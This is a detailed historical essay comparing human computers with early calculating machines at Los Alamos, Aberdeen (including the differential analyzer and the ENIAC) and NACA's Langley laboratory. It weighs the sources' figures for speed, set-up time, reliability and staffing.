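The accounts of who led disagree less than they seem to, because the hand group could have gone ahead in the first hours and still been about level after two days. Metropolis is the only eyewitness among these sources, and he spent much of his career building electronic computers, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate how well the hand group did. But he gave the interview decades later, and "as the day wore on" is too vague to outweigh the historians' figure of two days.

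Feynman's account doesn't mention a race. He described only a line of people who tested the program before the machines came, and said that the people got tired, whereas IBM machines could work three shifts. OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office, quotes this remark as though it were about the race. Feynman and Metropolis were probably describing two separate tests, since the machines were running in Metropolis's account and had not yet arrived in Feynman's. Harlow and Metropolis also wrote that each person in the race did one step, so the group probably used the same production line both times. However, Feynman may have merged the two events, or Metropolis may have remembered the first as a contest with real machines.

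Judging by the race, the machines caught up with the hand group's speed on this calculation in about April 1944, but conditions were unusual on both sides. The machine operators were beginners, and their machines were only days old. The hand group was using its fastest arrangement, with Feynman urging it on, and could not sustain the pace. If the two sides were equal over an eight-hour day, machines running for 24 hours would do three times as much. To run the hand group around the clock too, the laboratory would have had to find and house two more staffs.

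The punched-card machines also needed people. About 20 operators, most of them soldiers with some technical training, ran them around the clock six days a week. That was nearly as many people as in the whole hand-computing group.

### How three months became three weeks

According to Lewis, the first implosion problem took three months. Archer writes that the machines started on it within a week of their delivery on 4 April and finished in May, which allows eight weeks at most. Fitzpatrick writes that the operators finished in late April after about three months, which would mean they started before the machines arrived. The three months most likely include the preparation that began in February. If so, Archer's dates are a better guide to how long the machines took, and three months is closer to the time for the whole job.

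Lewis reports that the time needed for each problem later fell to about three weeks. Lewis and Fitzpatrick both count eight finished problems by the end of 1944, or almost one a month, which agrees with Archer's figure of less than one a month for the early period. From April to July 1945 the operators finished 12, or three a month, so output rose to between three and four times its earlier level. Feynman remembered a ninefold increase, from three problems in nine months to nine in three months, but this is probably an exaggeration.

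Harlow and Metropolis credit this growth to the three shifts and to better multipliers. Both surely helped, but something else must have changed in the spring of 1945. The new multipliers could multiply three numbers together, and two of them could divide, which saved operators from looking up reciprocals in a separate deck of cards. The laboratory was already using these multipliers by November 1944 and had run its machines day and night almost from the start, yet Archer finds no completed problems in March 1945 and then 12 in the next four months.

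The operators had been sending a single deck of cards around the room, so most of the machines stood idle at any moment. They began to run two or three problems at once, each on cards of a different colour, with the decks at different points in the cycle. OSTI credits Feynman with the idea, while Lewis credits the operators. Feynman wrote only that "we figured a way".

Suppose a deck has 50 cards and needs 12 operations. At five seconds a card, each operation takes about four minutes, or perhaps five with handling. One cycle then takes an hour, and a problem with 300 cycles takes 300 hours. If operators start two more decks at 20-minute intervals, and the decks never need the same machine at the same time, they finish three problems in just over 300 hours, though each problem still takes 300 hours.

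The physicist Robert Christy overlooked this distinction shortly before the first bomb test in July 1945. He asked for the results of a new problem within about a month, arguing that one problem should take two or three weeks because the group was finishing nearly two a month. Feynman replied that this was impossible, because each problem took much longer than that and the group finished so many only by working on several at once.

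The three-week figure may contain the same mistake. Los Alamos National Laboratory also gives it as the time for each problem, "three months each down to less than three weeks". At Archer's rate, the group finished a problem about every ten days in mid-1945. If it worked on two or three at a time, each took about 20 to 30 days. At the rate Christy mentioned, each took at least a month. In 1944, when the operators ran one problem at a time, they averaged about 34 days. So the time needed for a single problem may have fallen only a little, with most of the increase in output coming from working on several at once.

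The group's management also improved. Frankel had become so fascinated by the machines that he neglected the people running them. Feynman remembered him making a tabulator calculate and print a table of arctangents in one operation, although the laboratory already had such tables. Frankel lost the job in January 1945, and Feynman took over supervising the calculations.

Feynman thought the main problem was that nobody had told the operators what the numbers were for. He got permission to explain the project to them, and reported that they then worked nights without supervision and invented improvements. Archer dates this talk to about April 1945, when output jumped. The effect of the talk is uncertain, because Feynman was describing his own success and the coloured decks seem to have been introduced at about the same time. But the operators had to notice idle machines and find a use for them,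 which they were more likely to do if they cared about the result. By contrast, the laboratory did not tell the hand group what its work was for.

### What stayed with people

The implosion calculations always included some hand computing. When the simulated shock wave reached a boundary between two materials, the equations became too complicated for the card machines. The operators passed the numbers to the hand group, which calculated the crossing and returned the results once the wave was in uniform material again. The time for an implosion problem therefore includes hand computing, and there is no separate figure for the machines alone.

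The operators spent much of their time finding and correcting errors. Dust made the relays stick, and Harlow and Metropolis report at least one error in every third time step. The physicists had chosen a method in which small errors did not grow, so the operators ignored mistakes in the last digits and corrected only the larger ones, at first by rerunning the whole deck.

The operators found a faster way to correct errors while working on Christy's problem. Feynman had cleared everything else off the machines, and was annoyed to return after three days away and find cards of several colours in use. The operators had noticed that an error affected only the neighbouring cards in each cycle. If a slip spoils one card out of 50 and the error spreads by one card in each direction per cycle, five cards are wrong two cycles later. The operators can go back to the last correct deck, copy the ten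 cards around the slip, and run them through the three affected cycles and the next one. Four cycles with ten cards take less time than one with 50, so the small deck catches up before the main deck finishes its next cycle. The operators then swap in the correct cards. With this trick, and no other problems on the machines, they met Christy's deadline.

The hand group also kept the laboratory's small and varied jobs, typically analysing the geometry of an experiment or turning raw measurements into usable results. Harlow and Metropolis say these jobs took one person between a fraction of a day and a few days. The card machines were poorly suited to complicated calculations with little repetition, and a hand computer might well have finished one before the machines were ready to start.

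For one large job, the physicists did better with analytical methods than with either hand computers or punched-card machines. In these methods, physicists simplify equations until they can solve them with formulas. In late 1944 they were trying to calculate the radiation from the bombs, but their own machines were fully booked. The mathematician John von Neumann, a consultant to the laboratory, asked IBM for help, and IBM set up a new laboratory at Columbia under Eckert, which was running by May 1945. Its staff completed two time steps a day and mailed the results to New Mexico. Los Alamos eventually stopped the work because, Archer writes, it was slower than solving the radiation equations analytically. Comparing the machines only with hand computers would not have shown that people had a method that needed far less arithmetic.

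### The end of hand computing, and who wrote its history

The punched-card group kept buying machines after the war, adding newer multipliers in 1947 and 1948. In 1949 it began using card-programmed calculators, which did arithmetic with vacuum tubes and took their instructions from cards. The laboratory's electronic computer, the MANIAC, was fully operational by March 1952. According to *Computing at LASL in the 1940s and 1950s* (Lazarus, Voorhees and colleagues, 1978), implosion calculations that had taken several months on punched cards took a few days on the MANIAC. Even so, the laboratory kept its last card-programmed calculator until October 1956.

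Hand computing lasted almost as long. According to Archer, the staff used Marchants extensively for smaller calculations into the early 1950s, and Lewis dates the end of hand computing to the mid-1950s. That is about ten years after the race and several years after the ENIAC ran its first problem for Los Alamos in December 1945. By then, some of the hand computers had moved to the new machines. Lewis notes in a later article that they made up about half of the ten or so people who wrote programs for the MANIAC.

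Most histories leave out these later years. Lewis argues that this is partly because Metropolis and Herman Goldstine, who helped develop the ENIAC, wrote the first ones. Both were enthusiasts for electronic computing, and later historians relied on them. In their accounts, hand computing is a curiosity that came before the machines, and it is usually not mentioned after the IBM equipment arrives. Historians know about the hand computers themselves mostly from interviews recorded long after the war.

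The other accounts largely support Lewis. Harlow and Metropolis call the hand group's contribution important but don't mention it again after the race. Lazarus and colleagues give it a short section, then describe the machines in order. The museum says the IBM machines took over all large calculations after the race, which omits the boundary calculations that the operators kept sending back upstairs.

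Bias is only one explanation, though. Metropolis's account of the race, in which the hand group took a lead, is more favorable to the group than Lewis's. Lewis also points to the kind of work the group did. The card machines spent most of the war on implosion, so historians can easily connect them to the bomb. The hand group did short jobs for scientists all over the laboratory, who used the results in their own work, where they are hard to trace. For the same reason, it is hard to tell when machines began to do most of the computing at Los Alamos. Counting finished problems would not settle the question, because one implosion problem took weeks and a typical hand job took a day or two.

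## Artillery tables at Aberdeen and the ENIAC

It is easier to compare people with machines at the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory in Aberdeen, Maryland, than at Los Alamos, because Aberdeen kept making the same product, the firing table. Gun crews used firing tables to find how far to raise the barrel to hit a target at a given distance. The tables also included corrections for wind, air temperature and density, and the shell's weight and sideways drift. Every combination of weapon and ammunition needed its own table, according to U.S. Army Ordnance's *Electronic Computers Within the Ordnance Corps* (1961).

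The calculation starts from the angle of the barrel and shows where the shell will land, but a gunner knows where the target is and needs the angle. The staff therefore calculated trajectories for many angles and interpolated between them. If a shell fired at 20° lands 8,000 metres away and one fired at 21° lands 8,250 metres away, the table should give about 20.4° for a target at 8,100 metres. For the corrections, they calculated further trajectories with a different wind or a heavier shell.

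### Calculating a trajectory by hand

No simple formula gives the path of a shell, because air resistance changes with the shell's speed and height. During the First World War, the astronomer Forest Moulton introduced a method that calculates the shell's path in short time steps. *Programming men and machines* (Bullynck, 2015) describes how artillery officers then turned Moulton's method into printed forms and instructions that a person could follow without understanding the mathematics.

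At each step the human computer needed the drag factor E = G × H ÷ C. G is the air resistance at the shell's current speed, taken from a table based on test firings. H allows for the thinner air higher up, and C depends on the shape of the shell. Multiplying E by the shell's forward speed gives the forward speed lost per second. Multiplying E by the shell's upward speed and adding gravity gives the upward speed lost per second.

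The forms used logarithms, so most of the work was looking up numbers and adding them. Take a shell 2,000 metres up, moving forward at 400 metres a second and upward at 300, with invented values of 0.1 for G and 2 for C:

| Instruction | Result |
|---|---|
| Look up the squares of both speeds, add them, and use the sum to find log G | −1.00000 |
| Look up log H for a height of 2,000 metres | −0.09000 |
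| Copy the logarithm of 1/C | −0.30103 |
| Add the three to get log E | −1.39103 |
| Add log 400 and look up the number: loss of forward speed | 16.3 metres a second, each second |
| Add log 300, look up the number and add 9.8 for gravity: loss of upward speed | 22.0 metres a second, each second |

After one second the forward speed should be about 383.7 metres a second. But the drag has changed during that second, so the human computer recalculated it for the new speed and height. If G has fallen to 0.096, the shell is losing 14.5 metres a second each second. The average of the two losses is 15.4, so the corrected speed is 384.6 metres a second. The human computer repeated the correction until the figures stopped changing, then began the next step.

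Once someone had calculated a standard trajectory with Moulton's method, they could calculate slightly different ones in a single pass, without the repeated corrections. The method also adapted easily to new test firings, since a supervisor could hand out a new table of G and keep the same instructions.

### The differential analyzer

The head of Aberdeen's computing branch heard Vannevar Bush present plans for the differential analyzer at a mathematicians' meeting in 1929 and immediately asked about using it for ballistics. Aberdeen had its own analyzer by 1935. Bullynck estimates that it was about fifty times as fast as a human computer, excluding the time needed to prepare data and set up the machine.

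The machine was less reliable than that figure suggests. It needed mechanical amplifiers to drive its shafts, and *The ENIAC Story* (Weik, 1961) reports that these often failed near the end of a long trajectory, so the operators lost the whole run. In recollections that Bullynck quotes, Harry Polachek says the results were also less accurate than hand calculations.

The analyzer's small errors mattered most for the corrections. Suppose a tailwind carries a shell 10,040 metres instead of 10,000, and the analyzer can be off by 10 metres on each run. That error hardly matters to a gunner at such a range, but the correction for wind is the difference between the two runs, so it could come out anywhere from 20 to 60 metres. The shortcut that made neighbouring trajectories quick to calculate by hand therefore did not work on the analyzer. Harry Reed, a mathematician who joined the laboratory in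 1950, explains in Bergin's *50 Years of Army Computing* (2000), the record of a veterans' symposium, that the staff solved a separate set of equations for the corrections instead.

### Why the staff grew while the machines improved

At the start of the war the laboratory had only a handful of civilian computers. *Description of the ENIAC and Comments on Electronic Digital Computing Machines* (Eckert, Mauchly and colleagues, 1945) reports that by the war's end it had about 200, along with a large punched-card group and two analyzers. Officers still thought this was too little. The Army had hired the second analyzer in June 1942 from the Moore School of Electrical Engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, and it ran both machines day and night. Engineers at the school replaced the mechanical amplifiers with electronic ones and automated the tracing of curves. Weik writes that these changes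 raised the output of both analyzers at least tenfold.

Demand for tables grew faster still, because new guns, shells and bombs all needed them and better measurements added to the work. Before 1943 the laboratory had a few standard drag tables and used whichever fitted a new shell best. New electronic timing equipment then let it measure each new shell's drag quickly, so it had more drag tables to produce and more trajectories to calculate from them.

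Human computers were also worth hiring because a large staff could add substantially to the analyzers' output. The most widely quoted times for one trajectory are 20 hours by hand and 15 minutes on the analyzer, which makes the machine 80 times as fast as a person. At those rates, 200 people each working 48 hours a week could finish 480 trajectories a week, and an analyzer running nonstop could finish 672. The staff would therefore add over a third to the output of two analyzers. The actual increase could have been higher, because the analyzers stopped for set-up and repairs, or lower, because some of the 200 had other work. Hiring was also quicker than building another analyzer, since the one at Aberdeen had taken about two years.

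*Faster, Faster*, a chapter in the early computer history *Reckoners*, argues that the Army needed an electronic machine because a very large computing team cannot coordinate its work. This argument is weak when applied to firing tables, because each trajectory is a separate calculation and 400 people could have worked at once almost as easily as 200. Finding and training them in time was probably the harder problem.

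### The forecast that won the money

In August 1942 John Mauchly, a physicist at the Moore School who had learned to run a team of human computers there, wrote a short memorandum proposing an electronic calculator. It would follow the same step-by-step method that people used but do the arithmetic with vacuum tubes. According to Reckoners, Mauchly promised a trajectory in a minute or two. He developed the idea with his colleague John Brainerd and J. Presper Eckert, a young engineer unrelated to the astronomer Wallace Eckert. In April 1943 they proposed a machine much faster than both people and the analyzer, and the Army signed a contract that June.

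The finished ENIAC calculated a 60-second trajectory in 30 seconds, according to Weik. The memorandum's speed forecast was therefore roughly right, though the ENIAC was slightly faster than predicted. The forecast was remarkable because nobody had yet made so many vacuum tubes work together. Herman Goldstine, the mathematician who supervised the project for the Army, explained the risk at a 1996 panel whose transcript is in Bergin's volume. The ENIAC had over 17,000 tubes and sent out 100,000 pulses a second, so there were 1.7 billion chances of a failure every second, and a single failure could spoil the calculation. Some electronics experts had expressed doubts for this reason.

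The cost is harder to judge because the project grew. The first contract, for $61,700, paid for six months of research and a report. Nine supplements later extended it to a working machine, and the final total was $486,804, almost eight times as much. The designers had also widened their plans, from a machine for one type of equation to one that could handle most kinds of calculation. The increase therefore doesn't show that anyone underestimated the price eightfold.

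Mauchly had accurately forecast the ENIAC's speed, but the machine was finished too late to produce tables for the war. Paul Gillon, the officer responsible for the project, had tried to prevent delays by insisting on proven counting circuits rather than a new type of memory that could hold far more. Its builders still did not assemble it until the autumn of 1945, after the fighting had ended, so people, analyzers and slower digital machines had to produce the wartime tables. The Army accepted the ENIAC in July 1946, then had it taken apart and moved to Aberdeen, where it began working again only in August 1947.

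The Army also used relay machines at Aberdeen. The two IBM relay calculators arrived in December 1944, in time for the last months of the war. A larger relay machine from Bell Telephone Laboratories, the Model V, arrived in August 1947, the month the ENIAC restarted. The Model V took about a second per multiplication, while the ENIAC could do about 360 multiplications in that time.

### Testing the famous comparison

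The comparison of 20 hours by hand, 15 minutes by analyzer and 30 seconds by ENIAC goes back at least to Weik's 1961 article. Weik worked at Aberdeen and had help from Goldstine and Gillon, so the figures come from people who knew the work, but all three had reason to be proud of the ENIAC. The article also appeared more than a decade after the machine started, and it does not say who timed the calculations or when.

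Other accounts give different times for the hand calculation. The University of Pennsylvania's *The Need for Speed* puts it at 12 hours. An American Physical Society article first gives up to 40 hours and later repeats Weik's 20 hours. Neither names a source for the 12-hour or 40-hour figure.

| Account | By hand | By analyzer | By ENIAC | Hand time ÷ analyzer time | Hand time ÷ ENIAC time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
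| Weik | 20 hours | 15 minutes | 30 seconds | 80 | 2,400 |
| University of Pennsylvania | 12 hours | Not given | 30 seconds | – | 1,440 |
| APS, higher figures | Up to 40 hours | About 30 minutes | Not given | 80 | Up to 4,800, using Weik's 30 seconds |
| Reckoners | At least several hours | About 20 minutes | Not given | – | – |
| Bullynck | Not given | Not given | Not given | About 50 | – |

The ENIAC's advantage over a person therefore ranges from 1,440 to 4,800 times, depending on which figure a writer picks. Much of this spread may come from differences in flight time, since longer flights take longer to calculate by hand. Only the 20-hour figure comes with a flight time, 60 seconds, which works out to 20 minutes of work for each second of flight. At that rate a 36-second flight would take 12 hours and a two-minute flight 40 hours, so all three times could be right. The ENIAC's time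 would also change with the length of the flight, and the ratio would stay near 2,400. The APS figures fit this explanation, since both the hand time and the analyzer time are exactly twice Weik's.

But the ENIAC did not do the same arithmetic as a person. Human computers used elaborate formulas that drew on the results of several earlier steps, which let them take long steps. The ENIAC had no room for those results, because it could store only 20 numbers while calculating and the arithmetic itself took up about half of those places. It used the simpler Heun method, which corrects each step once, much as in the worked example, and needs very short steps to be accurate. The error in one Heun step shrinks with the cube of the step's length, so halving the length cuts the error per step to an eighth. Since there are then twice as many steps, the total error falls to about a quarter.

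The ENIAC did far more arithmetic per trajectory than a person, so the figure of 2,400 understates how much faster it calculated. But it probably overstates the ENIAC's advantage for a whole firing table, because people could use Moulton's shortcut for neighbouring trajectories. Reed recalled that on the ENIAC it was easier to calculate 10,000 trajectories from scratch.

The short steps also created new work for mathematicians. Rounding errors built up over so many steps, and Hans Rademacher studied how many digits the machine needed to limit them. The drag tables were rough, which had hardly mattered when people took long steps, but I. J. Schoenberg had to smooth them for the ENIAC. He later developed this work into the theory of splines, which are smooth curves made by joining simpler ones.

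### Set-up time and the slower ENIAC

Eckert and colleagues, who designed the ENIAC, divided a computing job into four steps: writing the problem in a form the machine could use, setting up the machine, running it, and putting the results into a usable form. They knew that faster arithmetic would achieve little if the other steps took most of the time.

They estimated, for example, that finding the air pressure on a pointed shell at supersonic speed would take a relay machine 25 hours for the arithmetic and 8 for printing. The ENIAC would take 5 minutes for the arithmetic and 20 to punch the results on cards, or about half an hour altogether. It would do the arithmetic 300 times as fast but complete the whole run only 66 times as fast.

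Trajectories required little reading or punching of cards, so the main delay was connecting the cables and setting the switches. In 1945 Eckert and colleagues expected this setup to take several hours, and thought the delay could be ignored when the ENIAC ran the same program for days. But Clippinger (1948), in *A Logical Coding System Applied to the ENIAC*, put the time needed to change problems at a day, and U.S. Army Ordnance wrote of "weeks of checking and set up time" for new problems. The Ordnance figure probably includes planning and testing the program.

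In 1948, following a suggestion by John von Neumann, Clippinger's group permanently wired the ENIAC to carry out 60 standard instructions, each with its own code number. The group included several of the women who had first programmed the machine. People then programmed it by setting these numbers on banks of switches that the designers had meant for tables such as G. Programs could be about four times as long, and Clippinger expected a change of problem to take an hour instead of a day. However, the ENIAC could no longer do several operations at once, and its computing speed fell by a factor of six.

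Whether the slower version finished a job sooner depended on the size of the job:

total time = set-up time + number of trajectories × time for each

Suppose the original ENIAC took 24 hours to set up and 30 seconds per trajectory, and the converted one took an hour to set up and 180 seconds per trajectory. The conversion would have saved 23 hours (82,800 seconds) of setup but added 150 seconds to each trajectory, so the two versions would have taken the same total time for 552 trajectories (82,800 ÷ 150).

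| Trajectories | Original ENIAC, hours | Converted ENIAC, hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.0 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 24.8 | 6.0 |
| 552 | 28.6 | 28.6 |
| 2,000 | 40.7 | 101.0 |

The break-even point is approximate. If Clippinger's "day" meant eight working hours, it falls to 168 trajectories. If set-up took 48 hours, which is only an assumption, it rises to 1,128. The 30-second figure is also uncertain, because Weik gives it just after describing work that the ENIAC finished in February 1949, so it may refer to the converted machine. In that case, the original machine would have needed only about five seconds per trajectory, and the break-even point would be 3,312. The conversion suited a laboratory with many short and varied problems, but it probably slowed the work on very large firing tables.

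The same formula shows when the ENIAC overtook the hand-computing staff. By Weik's figure, 200 people could each calculate one trajectory in 20 working hours. The original ENIAC would need 24 hours for set-up and 100 minutes to calculate all 200, so the staff would finish first. With 400 trajectories, each person would have to do two, and the ENIAC would finish more than 12 hours before them. The converted machine could do 200 trajectories in 11 hours and a single one in just over an hour. Although it was six times slower at arithmetic, it could finish before the staff on much smaller jobs than the original could. These figures assume that someone had already written the program and that the machine did not break down.

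### Breakdowns and useful hours

In July 1948 Clippinger reported that the ENIAC was under test about half the time. The permanent wiring made faults easier to trace, so he hoped the machine might produce more results than before, despite its lower speed. But even eliminating testing would only have doubled the useful hours, and the machine needed six times as many to make up for the lost speed. The rest of the gain had to come from quicker changes between problems.

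Vacuum tubes caused 90% of the interruptions. Eckert had tried to make them last by running them well below their rated limits, but the blowers could not remove enough heat in Aberdeen's humid climate. A routine check took about eight hours. Changes in the mains voltage also caused errors until the laboratory gave the ENIAC its own generator after 1950.

In its last six years the ENIAC worked without trouble for about 100 hours a week, up from at most 84 when it was being tested half the time. Reed, who arrived in August 1950, after the worst years, remembered it typically running for about two weeks without an error once it had settled down, so his account is consistent with the early complaints.

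U.S. Army Ordnance also credits the ENIAC with 80,223 hours of successful operation between 1946 and 1955. Only about 84,000 hours passed between its dedication in February 1946 and its shutdown in October 1955, and for several thousand of those it was disassembled or awaiting reassembly. The figure therefore cannot be a count of useful time, and presumably includes nearly every hour that the machine was assembled, whether or not it was producing results.

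### Which problems suited a machine

By 1949 Aberdeen had relay calculators as well as the ENIAC, and its staff had to decide what to run on them. A laboratory report from that year, which Bullynck quotes, gives three conditions for a suitable problem:

- It is reducible if basic arithmetic and existing tables can give a close enough answer.
- It is containable if the numbers, the intermediate results and the instructions all fit in the machine.
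- It is economical if the method is repetitive and general enough to justify the time of both the programmer and the machine.

A firing table met all three conditions, but it fit on the ENIAC only because the Heun method needed so little storage. Other problems were harder to fit. When General Electric wanted to simulate a guided missile, Reed objected that there were too many variables, but his supervisor told him to do it anyway. Reed had to store two numbers in each storage place, use all 3,000 switches and rewire one of the instructions.

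The laboratory found that the ENIAC had the shortest running times of its machines, but the Bell Model V could take programs of unlimited length from paper tape and was easier to switch to a new problem.

### The end of hand work on firing tables

People still calculated trajectories by hand after the ENIAC was dedicated. The laboratory hired Homé McAllister in 1946 to compute firing tables by hand, and McAllister moved to the ENIAC the next year. The ENIAC was the laboratory's main tool for calculating ballistic tables from 1949 to 1952. People therefore probably stopped calculating most trajectories by hand between 1947 and 1949, although no source gives a date.

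People still did other work on the tables by hand. When Reed arrived in 1950, the firing-table staff took the ENIAC's results, adjusted them by eye so that they changed smoothly from one line to the next, and wrote them on large sheets. A typist then copied the table. Reed offered to do all this by machine, as he had done for the people who made bombing tables. The staff refused because they had their own way of smoothing. When he asked what it was, they said it was hard to explain.

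Reed thought the adjustments were too small to matter to a gunner. But they did matter to the makers of artillery slide rules, who had trouble marking the scales if the numbers were uneven. The staff may also have wanted to protect their jobs. The typist's grade, for example, depended on how hard firing tables were to type.

Smoothing and copying tables by hand stopped being practical when the Army needed them for its 280-millimetre atomic cannon. An atomic shell had to burst in the air, so the tables had to cover different heights as well as different distances, and each column of an ordinary table became a whole page. Reed's group calculated the trajectories, interpolated between them by machine, and printed the finished tables on an IBM tabulator with a new ribbon and good paper.

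Reed does not date this job, but it came after he joined in August 1950 and probably before October 1955, when the laboratory shut down the ENIAC because newer computers were much cheaper to run. The firing-table staff kept doing the smoothing and copying themselves for at least three years after the ENIAC began work at Aberdeen, and stopped only when the tables became too large.

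## The computing pools at Langley

The human computers at the Langley laboratory in Hampton, Virginia, had more varied work than Aberdeen's firing-table staff, who made one product by an agreed method. Langley's computers worked with measurements from experiments that kept changing. The laboratory was the main research centre of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the US agency that became NASA in 1958. Its engineers typically chose a shape for a wing or propeller, tested a scale model in a wind tunnel, then kept altering one dimension slightly and retesting until no further change helped. At first they did the arithmetic themselves, which tended to slow the research, according to Smithsonian magazine's *“Hidden Figures” and Human Computers* (2018).

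### Why Langley formed a pool

In 1935 the Langley laboratory set up a central office of five women to take computing work off the engineers. One of them was Virginia Tucker, a former high school teacher with a mathematics degree, who arrived that September and later supervised all the laboratory's computing. Most of the work consisted of reading film, calculating and plotting, according to McLennan and Gainer's *When the Computer Wore a Skirt* (2012).

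The film showed manometers, which are tubes of liquid connected to small holes in the model. Air pressure at each hole moved the liquid in its tube, a camera photographed the tubes, and a computer read the heights from the film. Suppose the pressure at one hole is 30 units below that of the undisturbed air, and the wind in the tunnel exerts a pressure of 50 units. Dividing −30 by 50 gives a pressure coefficient of −0.6, which an engineer can compare with tests at other wind speeds. The computer then plotted the coefficients along the upper and lower surfaces of the wing. To find the lift, she could measure the area between the two curves by tracing its outline with an instrument called a planimeter.

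None of this arithmetic was difficult, but one series of tests could produce thousands of readings. Computers also needed judgement to smooth uneven data and organize the work to catch mistakes. Engineers used the checked results to design the next test, so slow computing delayed the whole research programme.

### The 1942 assessment

On 27 April 1942 R. H. Cramer, who represented the Curtiss aircraft company at Langley, wrote to a Curtiss personnel manager about how the company might set up a computing group like Langley's. He reported that the engineers admitted that "the girl computers do their work more rapidly and accurately than they would". McLennan and Gainer, apparently drawing on the same memorandum, add that the computers did more in a morning than an engineer alone could finish in a day.

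This is weak evidence about speed, because Cramer was passing on opinions and does not seem to have timed anyone. The engineers thought "mere repetitive calculations" wasted their training, so they had a reason to praise the people who did them instead. "An engineer alone" may also mean that one engineer was being compared with several computers. Still, the engineers had used the pool for more than six years, and they were conceding that other people were better at something they used to do themselves.

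A junior computer earned $1,440 a year, and a junior engineer started at $2,600. If each computer really did twice as much as an engineer, the same calculations cost about 28% as much in wages. Part of that saving came from paying women less. Former computers said that Langley often gave men with similar qualifications jobs as junior engineers.

The human baseline again depends on who is measured, since a machine that calculated twice as fast as Langley's engineers would only have matched Langley's human computers.

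### How large the staff became

Langley grew quickly during the war, and its computing staff grew with it. James Hansen's history of the laboratory, *Engineer in Charge* (NASA, 1987), reports that Langley employed fewer than 100 women before the war and nearly 1,000 by its end.

| Date | Human computers | Who the figure covers | All Langley staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1935 | 5 | The first pool | Not given |
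| 1942 | 75 | Women computers across the laboratory | 940 in 1941 |
| 1946 | About 400 | Women trained as computers up to then | About 3,200 in August 1945 |
| May 1958 | 10 | The West Area unit only | Not given |

Sources disagree about what the figure of 400 counts. McLennan and Gainer write that the department had trained about 400 women and placed them in sections around the laboratory, whereas NASA writes in a photograph caption that the department itself grew to about 400. The first version is more likely because, according to NASA's history, most of the women at Langley did office work, which leaves fewer than 500 for everything else, including riveting, welding, driving trucks and drawing illustrations. Some of the women trained since 1935 must also have left by 1946. The number employed at any one time was probably much lower than 400, though certainly well above the 75 of 1942.

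During the war, most of the larger wind tunnels and research divisions got their own computing sections. These took over most of the slide-rule work and curve plotting that engineers still did. Computers who stayed at one tunnel learned its instruments and corrections, and some became the authorities on them. Helen Willey, for example, edited a handbook on reducing data from the eight-foot transonic tunnel. The central office increasingly trained people for other groups and handled work they had no time for, so it had begun to lose its original role before Langley owned an automatic computer.

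### The West Area pool

In the 1940s Langley began hiring black women with college degrees as computers, and put them in a separate office in the new western part of the site. The World's *These black women were the mathematicians behind American spaceflight* (2016) reports that dozens more joined over the following decades. The West Computers did the same work as the white computers, but had to use separate toilets and sit at marked tables at the back of the cafeteria. The laboratory made every black computer take a chemistry course at Hampton Institute before starting, including Miriam Mann, who already had a chemistry degree when she applied in 1943.

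The West office calculated whatever the research groups sent it, and lent people to those that were short of staff. Dorothy Vaughan, a former mathematics teacher, led it from 1949. Smithsonian magazine reports that engineers often asked for her by name when they had a difficult calculation. Many white computers did not know the office existed, according to Beverly Golemba's interviews for an unpublished study.

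Segregation also affects what the size of this office can show about machines. Langley kept a separate West pool partly for reasons unrelated to the amount of computing, so it could also close the pool for such reasons.

### The Bell relay calculator

Langley's first large automatic machine was a Bell Model V, the same type of relay calculator as Aberdeen's. It used relays and was probably ready a little before 1947, although McLennan and Gainer call it electronic and date its arrival to that year. *Number, Please*, another chapter of *Reckoners*, gives December 1946 as the completion date of the first Model V. Blachman's *A Survey of Automatic Digital Computers* (1953) also lists Langley's machine as ready in 1946. A photograph from NASA's *Publicity Photos of Bell Computing Machines at 19 Foot Pressure Tunnel* (1947) shows that it was on site by 12 March 1947.

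The Model V took two seconds to add or multiply, including the time to fetch the numbers and store the answer (Smith, 1950, *A Survey of Large-Scale Digital Computers and Computer Projects*). Nobody seems to have timed it against Langley's staff, but an earlier Bell machine allows a rough comparison. That machine took about half a minute to divide one complex number by another. Complex numbers are the paired numbers that telephone engineers use to describe signals. *Number, Please* quotes an estimate that the machine was three times as fast as a person with a desk calculator, who would therefore have taken about 90 seconds. Each such division takes 11 ordinary operations, so the person needed about 8 seconds per operation.

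On that estimate, the Model V was four times as fast as a person. Its two calculating units could work on separate problems, which made it equal to about eight people. Langley's staff attended it for 80 hours a week and could leave it running the rest of the time. It could therefore do the arithmetic of about 16 people working 40-hour weeks if it ran only while attended, or 34 if it never stopped. The machine was a useful addition, but the laboratory had trained hundreds of human computers.

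Most of their work was also unsuitable for the machine. Blachman describes the Model V as best suited to repetitive calculations with little input, but wind-tunnel tests produced a lot of input and needed only a few operations on each number. If a test gave 3,000 pressure readings, each requiring one subtraction and one division, a person would need about 13 hours for the arithmetic, and one unit of the Model V a little over three. But someone would first have to punch the readings into paper tape. *A Relay Computer for General Application* (Williams, 1947) recommends having two typists punch the same data and a machine compare their tapes. At 10 seconds a number, the two typists would together need almost 17 hours.

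But an equation that needs 20,000 operations on ten starting numbers would take a person about 44 hours and one unit of the Model V 11 hours, with only a few minutes of typing. So Langley used the Model V for the equations of transonic flow, where air moves at close to the speed of sound. People still read film, reduced test data and plotted curves. A 1952 photograph shows a Langley computer reading data through a microscope, with a desk calculator beside her.

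Sara Bullock headed a separate computing group that programmed the machine. Learning to write programs took two or three months. The programmers still broke each problem into the steps a person would follow by hand, but then punched those steps into tape.

Langley kept hiring human computers after 1946, including Marilyn Heyson in 1951 and Katherine Johnson in 1953. The NASA histories give no total for these years, so it is unclear whether the staff grew. If it did, the growth was probably small compared with the wartime expansion, which ended before the machine arrived.

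### Checking the relay machine

People had less reason to repeat the Model V's arithmetic by hand than that of most early machines. The Model V represented each decimal digit with seven relays, exactly two of which had to be on. If dust kept one from closing, the count was wrong and the machine stopped before using the faulty digit. Relays failed two to five times a day on average. When nobody was there to fix a failure, the machine could switch to a problem on its other unit.

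The relay check could not detect a mistake in the program or the data, since relays can work correctly on wrong numbers. Blachman blames human error for all the time that the two Model V installations lost to erroneous results. Checking therefore shifted from the arithmetic to the tapes and the program, which is probably why Bell's designers provided for two typists.

### IBM computers and the end of the pool

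Relay machines soon fell behind electronic computers, the slowest of which were at least ten times as fast as the Model V. *Number, Please* lists the Model V as dismantled in 1958. By then NACA had electronic machines. A picture in *Space History Photo* shows a man and a woman using an IBM 704, an electronic stored-program computer, for aeronautical research on 21 March 1957, presumably at Langley.

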